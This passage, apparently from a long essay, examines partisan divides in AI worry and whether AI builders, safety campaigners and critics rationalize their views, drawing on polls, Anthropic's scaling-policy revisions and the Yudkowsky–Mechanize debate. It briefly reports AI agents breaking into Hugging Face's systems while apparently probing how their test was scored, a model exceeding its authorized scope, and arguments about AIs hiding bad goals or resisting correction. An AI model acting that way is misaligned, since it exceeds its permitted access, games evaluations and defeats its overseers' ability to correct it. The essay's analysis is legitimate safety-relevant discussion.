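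In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) show experimentally that beliefs about AI's effects can at least change opinions on policy. They presented AI's environmental effects as good or bad to 2,142 Americans. Those who read the positive version became more optimistic and less supportive of regulation.

### The events and warnings of 2026

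In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, current and former employees of Anthropic, another AI company, warned that AI could kill everyone, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. These events may have increased worry, but they came too late to have opened the gap, since Pew's survey was in June. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* had already reported a 13-point rise over two years in the share of liberals who were extremely or very worried about AI. By March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*.

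Earlier advances in AI could have had a similar effect, but then conservatives should have become more worried too. In Pew's surveys, 52% of all adults were worried in both 2023 and 2026, because worry rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans, and the two changes cancelled out.

How much people learn from a warning may also depend on who gives it. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports on two rounds of focus groups. The first script referred to Amodei and two other heads of AI companies, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and participants thought the future dangers it described were conjecture. When the researchers replaced those references with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, participants no longer found the dangers implausible. Most had never heard of the break-in, so it can't yet have changed many opinions outside the focus groups. Focus groups are small, and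 Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two messages. But the result suggests that a real event can persuade people more than an executive's prediction. If conservatives trust those executives less than liberals do, warnings alone could widen the gap, while an event like the break-in might worry both groups.

Worry about AI has also grown in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the September warnings. American party cues probably had little to do with that increase, so events or the spread of AI can apparently raise worry without them. We would learn more about the American gap from knowing whether the British left and right have diverged.

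### Different liberals

If worried moderates began to call themselves liberal, the average liberal would become more worried even though nobody's opinion of AI had changed. This could account for part of the rise, but it would take an enormous change in membership to account for all of it. Suppose every newcomer since 2023 was worried and nobody left. If n is the number of newcomers for each original liberal, then:

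(0.42 + n) / (1 + n) = 0.61

This gives n ≈ 0.49, so the number of liberals would have had to grow by about half. Alternatively, nearly a third of the original liberals could have stopped calling themselves liberal, but only if all those who stopped were unworried. Neither seems likely in three years.

The jobs liberals and conservatives do may matter more. *The Politics of AI*, a study based on Gallup surveys of workers, finds that Democrats tend to work in occupations more exposed to AI. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats used AI frequently at work, compared with 25% of Republicans, but education accounted for the difference. Pew found that the share of Democrats expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the share of Republicans barely changed. Some Democrats may be worried because they have watched AI do parts of their own jobs. But people who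 worry about job losses don't necessarily worry about extinction.

### Asking people for their reasons

Pollsters could ask people why they are or aren't worried about AI. In 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans about a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the written explanations of the 342 people who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

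| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Of the younger people who disagreed, 43.3% said that other problems mattered more, compared with 27.8% of the older ones. Climate change often came up as one of these problems. Many of the people who gave this reason may have objected only to the comparison with nuclear war, and could still support action on AI.

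Rethink Priorities warns that the reasons people gave may be post-hoc rationalizations, since people may not know what produced their answers. It adds that someone with several sufficient reasons would still disagree even if she gave up the one she mentioned. Party isn't among the reasons in the table. This may mean that party had no influence in 2023, but people in party-cue experiments sincerely deny that party influenced them even when researchers can measure its effect.

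Changes in AI have made some of these reasons easier to test. A person who said in 2023 that AI wasn't a threat yet should be more worried now if she accepts that it has become much more capable. Researchers could interview the same 342 people again. If those who had answered "not yet" were no more worried but now gave a different reason, this would suggest that the original reason had little influence on their opinion. The sample came from an online platform and wasn't nationally representative, but that matters less when comparing each person's answers over time.

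### How feelings about AI affect the reading of evidence

Once two groups feel differently about AI, new evidence may not bring their views back into agreement. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested this in Germany by adapting the tables from the motivated numeracy experiments. One table reused the numbers from the skin-cream study, relabelled as test drives with and without a dangerous fault. In one version, self-driving cars were more reliable than ordinary ones but looked less reliable at a glance.

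Other tables compared clerks with AI at issuing parking permits, and psychiatrists with AI at predicting whether prisoners would reoffend. Some participants saw the figures labeled "A" and "B" instead. The researchers also swapped the numbers so that AI did better in some versions and worse in others. Beforehand, they had measured how participants felt about AI and whether participants wanted stricter government regulation of it. The first study had 1,692 participants and the second had 2,464.

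Feelings about AI made no difference when the labels were neutral. In the parking-permit version with the real labels, people whose feelings strongly favoured the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who saw neutral labels. Those whose feelings strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely to choose it. The pattern was similar in the self-driving car version, but in the prisoner version feelings had a clear effect only when they opposed the correct answer. Wanting stricter regulation had a clear effect only in the prisoner version, where it reduced correct answers by up to 15 points. The effects of people's attitudes didn't vary much with their political ideology.

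These effects are large, but wishes may not explain all of them. Participants in the parking-permit study chose correctly only 52% of the time on average, so many were probably guessing, and people who guess tend to pick the answer they expect. Hemesath and Tepe note that people may treat the table as a signal from a source they don't fully trust, and give it less weight when it contradicts what they believe. To test this, they suggest varying who supposedly produced the figures. The study can't show where the feelings came from, but it does show that differences in feeling can affect how people read simple figures about AI even when political ideology plays little part. Such differences might help sustain the American gap, whatever caused it.

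### Data that could separate the explanations

Surveys that interview the same people repeatedly would be the most useful for testing these explanations, and Pew already draws its samples from a standing panel. If liberals became more worried only because different people now use the label, people who called themselves liberal in both years should have changed their answers little. If cues were responsible, people who learned Trump's position between two interviews should have changed their answers more than similar people who hadn't heard it. Surveying the same people just before and just after the Hugging Face break-in would show whether those who heard about it changed their minds.

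Most experiments on AI have not varied the position of a party leader. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a study of 2,144 Americans, found that messages describing a chatbot as politically biased made it less persuasive. This result concerns trust in a chatbot's arguments, not worry about AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment due to run until November 2026, asks people to reflect on different parts of their identity before they divide a donation between groups working on AI's economic and social effects.

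A more direct experiment would describe a proposed limit on AI and randomly vary both whether Trump supports it and whether it becomes law, then ask YouGov's question about the end of humanity. Liberals who think limits reduce the danger should be less worried when the proposal becomes law, whether or not Trump supports it. If their answers depend mainly on whether he supports it, they are reacting to him.

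The next change of government could provide a less controlled test. The political scientist Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, points out that if voters are sorting themselves by ideology, their opinions of AI should follow their principles regardless of which leaders run AI policy. If a Democratic president embraced the AI industry after 2028, liberals who had been worried because of who ran AI policy should relax, while those who had been worried because of their principles should not. By then, however, AI will also have changed and given both groups other reasons to change their minds.

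## Are the people who build AI, or those who warn against it, rationalizing?

Most voters have little to gain or lose from their opinions about AI, but people who build AI or warn against it for a living have salaries, reputations and friendships that depend on theirs. Each side accuses the other of inventing reasons for self-serving views. A motive doesn't refute anyone's argument. It also doesn't show that a person is rationalizing, because almost everyone in this dispute has one. Showing that someone is rationalizing takes further evidence, such as private reasons that differ from their public ones, or a principle they give up as soon as it conflicts with their interests.

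### Building something you think is dangerous

Many people who develop advanced AI know the arguments that it could cause a catastrophe, and they develop it anyway. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that this causes cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, because hardly anyone wants to see themselves as a villain. Ideas that relieve this discomfort will tend to spread, whether or not they are true. Nobody has to design them, because people constantly recombine old ideas and repeat the combinations that ease the discomfort.

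Successionism, the view that it would be good for AI to replace humanity, relieves the strain completely, because it makes an engineer who helps build the replacement a hero. Kulveit lists older ideas that successionists can draw on. Some describe humans as cruel and irrational apes, or compare loyalty to humanity with racism. Others treat AIs as humanity's children, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did when he called future machines "mind children", or claim that nobody can prevent the replacement. Kulveit expects the pressure to be greatest on people closest to the development of advanced AI, and to grow as such AI gets nearer.

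Kulveit supports this account with quotations but no data. Researchers could test it by asking AI developers and similar programmers in other industries whether they would accept being replaced, then asking again after some of them changed jobs. A single survey wouldn't be enough, because people who already like the idea of artificial successors may choose to work on AI. Moravec welcomed artificial successors in *Mind Children* in 1988, when few people expected advanced AI soon, so the strain of building something dangerous probably didn't produce his view. That strain could still help explain why the idea appeals to more people now.

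The account is also hard to test because several other beliefs would relieve the same tension. Kulveit mentions three milder ones: that the risk is not that high, that people have to work close to AI to make it safer, and that it is better if the good guys build it. The engineer holds the first. The theory can explain afterwards why a builder adopted any of the four, but it doesn't predict which one a given person will choose. Kulveit advises readers to be suspicious of any idea that resolves the tension and makes them heroic. A campaigner who thinks she belongs to the small group trying to save the world should be suspicious of that belief for the same reason.

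### "Better us than others"

The milder belief with the largest practical effect has been that good people should build AI before bad people do. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to control advanced AI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic as a more careful company. Musk, who had also left, founded xAI in 2023. Critics say that all these founders wanted to build AI and used the argument to justify doing so.

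It is suspicious that so many people who wanted to build AI concluded that they were the right people to do it. They can't all be the most careful, but their case for building it doesn't require that. A company has to be more careful than whoever would otherwise take its place, and several companies could be. It also has to do more good by being careful than harm by adding another competitor to the race. Founders have an obvious reason to underestimate that harm, and an outsider can't easily measure it.

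Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI made private papers public, so we can compare some of what the founders said in private with what they said in public. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A few months earlier, he had written on his public blog that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. His private reason therefore fitted his public one, and he had it before he had an AI company to defend. However, he also proposed an AI project in the same email, so his wish to build AI may already have made the argument look stronger to him.

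Other documents fit the public account less well. OpenAI had presented its openness as a benefit to the world, but in January 2016 its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that in the meantime sharing everything helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. In private notes from 2017, another co-founder, Greg Brockman, asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. When the notes became public in January 2026, OpenAI replied that Musk's side had quoted them selectively. Lawyers on both sides choose what to quote, so the documents are filtered evidence. Brockman could also have both wanted to be rich and sincerely believed that OpenAI would make AI safer. But the notes are direct evidence that he thought about the money, which critics of other builders usually have to assume.

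### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training AI models if its safeguards fell behind. Many people had taken this promise as the company's main assurance of safety. It came from Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protections against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes the original wording, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards don't keep up.

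The promise had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an assessment for the research organization GovAI, explains that the first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, broadened the exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act.

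The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model is now only a recommendation. Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. The term means roughly that the model could do, or greatly speed up, the work of large research teams. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own don't yet match theirs. The company added regular public reports on risk and a list of safety goals on which it will grade itself. It had revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

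In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. The first is that tests often can't establish whether a model has become dangerous. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. The second is that governments have become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The third is that the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic also argues that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. One executive told TIME, in a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

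Holden Karnofsky, whose essays the sceptical forecasters had to read, led the revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He could see no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much, and he didn't think either was a good idea. He also thinks the old policy damaged the company's judgement because, to avoid a pause, staff would constantly have had to argue that a model was below the threshold or that its safeguards were good enough. In effect, he is saying the promise to pause encouraged motivated reasoning inside Anthropic.

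Critics see a pattern of promises that are dropped once they become hard to keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), quotes Ruben Bloom, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI. When it did, the scaling policy became the reason not to worry, and now Anthropic has weakened that too. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had publicly told a doubter that the conditions for pausing were very clear. Hubinger now replies that he was describing what the conditions were and never claimed they couldn't change. Karnofsky says he never expected companies to pause voluntarily, and that his earlier writing recommended escape clauses.

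Breaking a promise is different from rationalizing, though. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants people to hold the company accountable for having made it. Anthropic might have changed its policy for the reasons it gave and still have misled people earlier. Comparing what each explanation predicts helps show whether those reasons caused the change.

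| | Competition is the real reason | The wish to keep building is the real reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the promise became costly | Anthropic already gives this reason | The reason appears only when Anthropic needs it |
| Anthropic gets far ahead | It delays until it can argue that its model is safe | It decides that its lead is too small to count |
| Competitors agree to slow down | It slows down too | It finds another reason to continue |
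| Dealings with governments | It pushes hard for rules that bind everyone | It supports only rules that cost it little |

The evidence on the first prediction favours Anthropic, since competition appeared as an exception in 2023 and more prominently in 2024. But an exception for emergencies has become the normal rule, and Anthropic may now be the first to cross a threshold. The evidence on governments is less favourable. Williams and Freund, who came to approve of the revision on balance, think Anthropic campaigns for regulation less than its own argument requires. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down fits the company's explanation better, though calling for a slowdown requires much less sacrifice than delaying.

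Nobody has yet tested the other two predictions. Mowshowitz has promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. In August 2026 the company reported, in a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It released new models on 1 and 22 September, so the pause hardly meets his condition.

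A commenter on Karnofsky's post complained that nobody had mentioned the money. Amodei stands to become a billionaire when Anthropic sells shares to the public, and Karnofsky is married to the company's president. Both already had financial interests in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, so having an interest can't by itself explain why the company later dropped it. But investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in the month it dropped the promise, so a long pause would have cost its owners far more than one in 2023.

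### Is talk of danger a sales pitch?

Kulveit's theory assumes that builders believe AI is dangerous and look for relief from the strain of causing that danger. Critics also often accuse builders of talking about the danger only because it helps them sell AI. The two charges can't both fully explain the same person's warnings, since someone who doesn't believe in the danger feels no strain about causing it.

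The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026) describes how warnings about AI could help a company attract investors. A company that warns that AI is the most consequential technology in history is also telling investors how valuable it could be, and it can stand out from its rivals by presenting itself as the responsible developer. The article's main evidence is timing. In January 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the dangers of AI, and 17 days later the company raised $30 billion.

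This is weak evidence because Anthropic warns about AI so often. If a company published a warning on the first day of every 30-day month and raised money on a random day, the money would arrive within 17 days after a warning more than half the time, even if investors ignored the warnings. A better test would be whether companies that warn raise money on better terms than similar companies that don't. The magazine also criticizes Amodei's proposals, such as transparency laws and progressive taxes, as too modest for someone who believes that civilization is at risk. But it then argues that competition would prevent builders from stopping even if they wanted to. If so, their failure to stop is poor evidence that they don't believe their own warnings.

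In 2026, AI companies sometimes took safety measures that cost them money, which they wouldn't be expected to do if their talk of danger were only a sales pitch. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks that summer and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. A company gains little from advertising a product as dangerous if it then refuses to sell it.

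These acts don't prove that fear of extinction was the reason, however. They came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, when another incident could have brought lawsuits and stricter laws. Businesses also don't want to buy a model that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have withdrawn it for commercial reasons. Altman's 2015 blog post is better evidence against the charge, because he called AI a threat to humanity when he had no AI to sell. He didn't start warning about AI in order to sell it, though warnings may have become useful for that since.

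### Are the warnings ideology or religion?

Some critics trace the beliefs of both builders and warners to a shared ideology. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres call it the "TESCREAL bundle", after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres think these movements, despite their differences, share a hope that technology will transform humanity and carry it into space. Accelerationists want to build advanced AI as fast as possible, while many longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, want to slow down until it is safe. In *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (Truthdig, 2023), Torres places the two groups about an inch apart on an imaginary map of ideologies five feet wide, and researchers who study AI's present harms about three feet away.

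Torres has evidence besides a motive. Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist, wants civilization to capture ever more energy and expand beyond the Earth. The longtermist William MacAskill has written that people should hope future civilization will be big. Verdon has said that the two movements "align on quite a few things". *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), an editorial in *Science*, also traces accelerationism to a broader political ideology.

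However, a shared ideology can't explain why its members disagree about the danger. Verdon puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at zero or nearly zero, while many longtermists think it is high. The ideology may explain why longtermists think the question matters so much, because they count trillions of possible future people among the victims. But people can care about it without being longtermists, since a 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. In a 2023 reply, Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes, who is a transhumanist, compared the TESCREAL thesis to a conspiracy theory and objected that it overlooks transhumanism's left-wing tradition.

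Accounts by former believers may support a weaker version of the thesis. In *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, one recalls reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and then adopting the rest of the rationalist picture "almost by default". That sounds like Converse's voters, who adopted a package of ideas without working out how they were connected. Another has written that AI risk appealed to her because it seemed to give her mathematical skills cosmic importance. These are only two people, and they explained their old beliefs after rejecting them, when such explanations are easy to find.

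Both sides of the debate about AI risk have been compared to religion. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and calls its method "more theology than science". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. They say the book concerns all-powerful beings that don't exist yet, explains them through parables, relies on long chains of reasoning, and ends with humanity either saved or destroyed. They add that it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares just by calling them religious leaders. On the other side, Verdon says people should follow the "will of the universe". Torres describes both sides as seeking a heavenly utopia.

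### Can anything count against the warnings?

The more serious part of the Mechanize critique is that no observation seems to count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that training gives AI systems strange goals that developers can neither predict nor control. Barnett and colleagues object that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a friendly chatbot is weak evidence of friendly goals, because its developers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. Barnett's group compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, but nobody has trained the colleague to look generous in the way developers trained the chatbot to sound friendly.

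The two sides draw different conclusions from the same friendly chatbot because they disagree about how well training can hide bad goals. Suppose an AI with good goals would behave well in ordinary use with probability 0.99. If training would make an AI with bad goals behave well with probability 0.95, good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of only 1.04 in favour of good goals. If an AI with bad goals would behave well only half the time, the ratio is about 2.

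Barnett's group also dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of training to evolution, which shaped humans to survive but left them with a taste for ice cream. Evolution, they argue, can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns during her life, whereas training adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They think training is more like a child learning the values of her culture, which are fairly predictable. They also make the engineer's argument about gradual improvement. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that gradual improvement works only while an AI is too weak to resist correction, and that developers will get one try after that. Barnett's group expect a long intermediate period in which AIs, like Microsoft, are hard to control but can't take over the world.

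If no present observation can refute the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares, none can refute its rival. Someone who expects gradual correction to keep working can explain every success so far, but so can someone who expects it to fail later. The break-in at Hugging Face also fits both theories. METR's investigators concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored. Yudkowsky could cite this as an example of goals nobody intended, but Barnett's group had already named cheating of this general kind as a plausible risk. Neither side can claim the attack as a successful prediction unless it said beforehand how probable such an attack was.

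Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily developers would make today's AI friendly, and later maintained that their theory had always allowed for it. A rationalizer would also explain events only after they happened. If the two had made a clear prediction and dropped it when it failed, that would be good evidence of rationalization. But Barnett and colleagues concede that the earlier claims may have been too vague to rule anything out. That would be a fault in the theory, but it wouldn't prove that Yudkowsky and Soares held their belief before they had reasons for it.

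### Warning is a career too

Readers of the Mechanize essay quickly began arguing about financial motives. One complained that he couldn't trust an argument against AI risk from people whose company would profit from faster AI. Another replied that Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pays him $600,000 a year, and that donors might stop giving if he announced that the danger was small. Others pointed out that AI companies pay some of their researchers more than that, and that Barnett could make far more from Mechanize than Yudkowsky makes from warning about AI.

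Barnett says he has been publicly sceptical about AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. He adds that he could have made more money by keeping quiet and working on his business, and he thinks friends and colleagues influence such views more than money does. Yudkowsky says he has changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001, he told his main funder, who had paid him to build powerful AI quickly, that making it safe might be a problem. In the early 2020s, he announced that technical research on safety would not succeed in time. He also received a gift of cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind again.

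Both men argue that their belief came before the money. If they are right, money didn't create either belief, but it could still help sustain it. Yudkowsky's change in 2001 is the better evidence, because he told a funder something the funder had reason not to want to hear. But that was 25 years ago, and he would now lose his reputation for predicting disaster if he changed his mind. Barnett would find it hard to run his company if he became convinced that faster AI was dangerous.

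### Those who dismiss AI or its risks

Academics, writers and artists have a motive to think badly of AI because it threatens their work and status. In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a Boston University group that includes the philosopher Joshua May, argue that this motive leads many critics to accept weak arguments. Critics don't have to invent these arguments, because other people supply them in what Dan Williams calls a marketplace of rationalizations. Repeating the arguments also shows loyalty to colleagues. The group then examines the arguments themselves.

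Some critics argue that using chatbots seriously harms the climate. According to Kumar and colleagues, a year of heavy use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for 14 tonnes, about 1,300 times as much. They note that data centres had existed for decades, but critics began to worry about their environmental cost only once people disliked AI for other reasons. Critics also argue that AI companies steal from the artists and writers whose work they train on. Many intellectuals who now say this used to defend music sharing, remixes and free access to scientific papers.

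A principle that changes when a person's interests change is much better evidence of rationalization than a motive alone. But both changes could have other explanations. Data centres have grown enormously because of AI, which gave people a new reason to worry about them, and Kumar's group admit that the concern about future growth is stronger. Someone can also consistently think that students may copy from a large company but a large company may not copy from struggling artists. It would be more convincing to show that particular people applied a principle to one case and refused to apply it to a similar one than to compare the opinions of intellectuals in general.

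The essay is mainly about people who dismiss AI's usefulness, and its argument doesn't extend easily to people who dismiss the risk of extinction. A novelist who feels threatened by AI may want to believe it will never be good enough to replace her, which would also make it seem too weak to destroy humanity. But she may equally want to believe it is terribly dangerous, so that governments will stop it. Kumar and colleagues include the risk of extinction among the better arguments against AI. They are also mostly academics, with the same interests at stake as the critics they describe, yet they reached a different conclusion.

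People may also dismiss the risk because the thought of it is unbearable. Kulveit includes this dread among the tensions that AI creates, and Alexander's theory of motivated reasoning would explain how people learn to avoid the thought. But nearly everyone wants to survive, so that wish can't explain why only some people worry, unless people differ in how well they tolerate fear. Many people also tell pollsters that they worry about AI ending humanity, so they can at least admit the thought. Researchers could test this explanation by giving some people a practical way to reduce the danger, then asking everyone how large they think it is. If dread makes people deny the risk, those given a way to reduce it should find it easier to acknowledge.

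### Which charges have more than a motive behind them

Every camp has a motive for its views, and several of the charges of rationalization have little evidence beyond that motive. The sales-pitch charge depends on the timing of funding rounds, and nobody has tested Kulveit's theory or the role of dread. Money also doesn't explain Yudkowsky's and Barnett's views well if they held them before they could profit from them.

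The OpenAI papers are better evidence, because they reveal a reason for openness that the company didn't advertise. Anthropic's successive promises and the intellectuals' change of mind about copyright are also evidence of more than a motive, although an honest explanation fits most of the facts in both cases. Gebru and Torres have good evidence of a shared ideology, but that ideology doesn't predict whether someone thinks AI will cause a catastrophe.

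Builders may look worse in this comparison partly because people have investigated them more. A lawsuit exposed the private emails of OpenAI's founders, and Anthropic published a policy that critics could compare with its later conduct. No court has made MIRI or the critics of AI hand over their correspondence, so nobody knows whether their private reasons match their public ones.

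## How should one weigh an argument about AI from someone with a stake in it?

Almost everyone who writes about AI for a living has a stake in it, so a reader who refused to listen to interested people would have hardly anyone left to learn from. When she can check a whole argument, she can ignore who made it. Usually she can check only part of it, and has to decide how far to trust the speaker on the rest. The research on motives and filtered evidence suggests a procedure:

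1. Split the argument into premises that outsiders can check and judgements that they can't.
2. Ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing if the facts had been different.
3. Give more weight to statements that cost the speaker something.
4. Look for predictions that the speaker made in advance.
5. Put the same questions to people on your own side.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in September 2026 that is a good test case. He stood to gain and lose a lot from its argument, and outside researchers later examined some of the evidence for it.

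### What Amodei claimed

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. This and the break-in at Hugging Face had convinced him that the whole industry should slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted to limit exports of advanced chips so that China would not overtake the United States during the slowdown.

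| Claim | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| AI has advanced much faster since about the summer | Compare the test scores of successive models, including unreleased ones |
| AI's help in building AI is the main reason | Examine a company's records of computing power, staff and AI use |
| Limits on chip exports can keep China behind during a slowdown | Track Chinese models, though this gives only a partial answer |
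| An extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the risk | Nobody can check this yet, because it is a judgement about research that hasn't happened |

Without this step, a reader convinced by the claim about acceleration may accept the slowdown because of it, even though the slowdown needs its own support. Speakers seldom say where the judgements begin, and the podcast guests in Koçak's study often left their value judgements unstated.

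### What he stood to gain and lose

An AI that speeds up its own development is an attractive thing to describe to investors, and Anthropic was already preparing to sell shares when the essay appeared. It had sent regulators a confidential draft of the sale documents (Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). On 18 November, Anthropic priced the shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). The company sold 956 million of them, and existing owners sold another 23.6 million for almost $2 billion. Those owners were its seven founders, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They still hold about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at that price (The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026).

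A slowdown could also protect Anthropic's lead. Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a blog post on the essay, that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the most advanced work. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a limit that applied only to the most advanced models would let weaker companies catch up, so the details of any rule matter a great deal to Amodei.

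On the other hand, slower development means later products and less revenue. Telling the public that AI companies are not fully in control of their systems could frighten customers and lead to strict laws. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the proposal, and Anthropic needs good relations with the government and its chip supplier. The claim that AI is accelerating suits Amodei's interests better than the request for a slowdown does.

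### Would he have said it anyway?

Amodei has warned about AI so often that a reader learns little from another general warning. But in this essay he also wrote that he had changed his mind over the past few months about a slowdown, which he said had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. A change in what someone says is usually more informative than a repetition if nothing else changed at the same time, but here the share sale was also approaching.

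Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's progress has clearly sped up. She guesses that Amodei would be 90% likely to say so if it were true. She puts the chance at 60% if it were false, since he might want to impress investors or might mistake a few good months for a trend. If he does say so, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and her probability rises only to 60%.

Comparing a company's public and private statements can improve on such guesses. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in a private version. Its central estimate there was just under a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true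 figure was above twofold.

Anthropic may have had a reason to prefer the lower number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So the public wording in August was slightly too reassuring. That wording also counts against the theory that Anthropic invented the acceleration for investors, because a company doing that would be unlikely to have played the acceleration down a month earlier.

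### How much did it cost him?

A statement against the speaker's interest is strong evidence when he would be unlikely to make it unless it were true. People do seem to find such statements persuasive. In experiments published in 2017, the political scientist Adam Berinsky tested corrections of the false rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels". A correction from a Republican politician, whose party stood to gain from the rumour, was especially effective. Whether people should be persuaded by such a statement depends on how much the speaker really stands to lose by making it.

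In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

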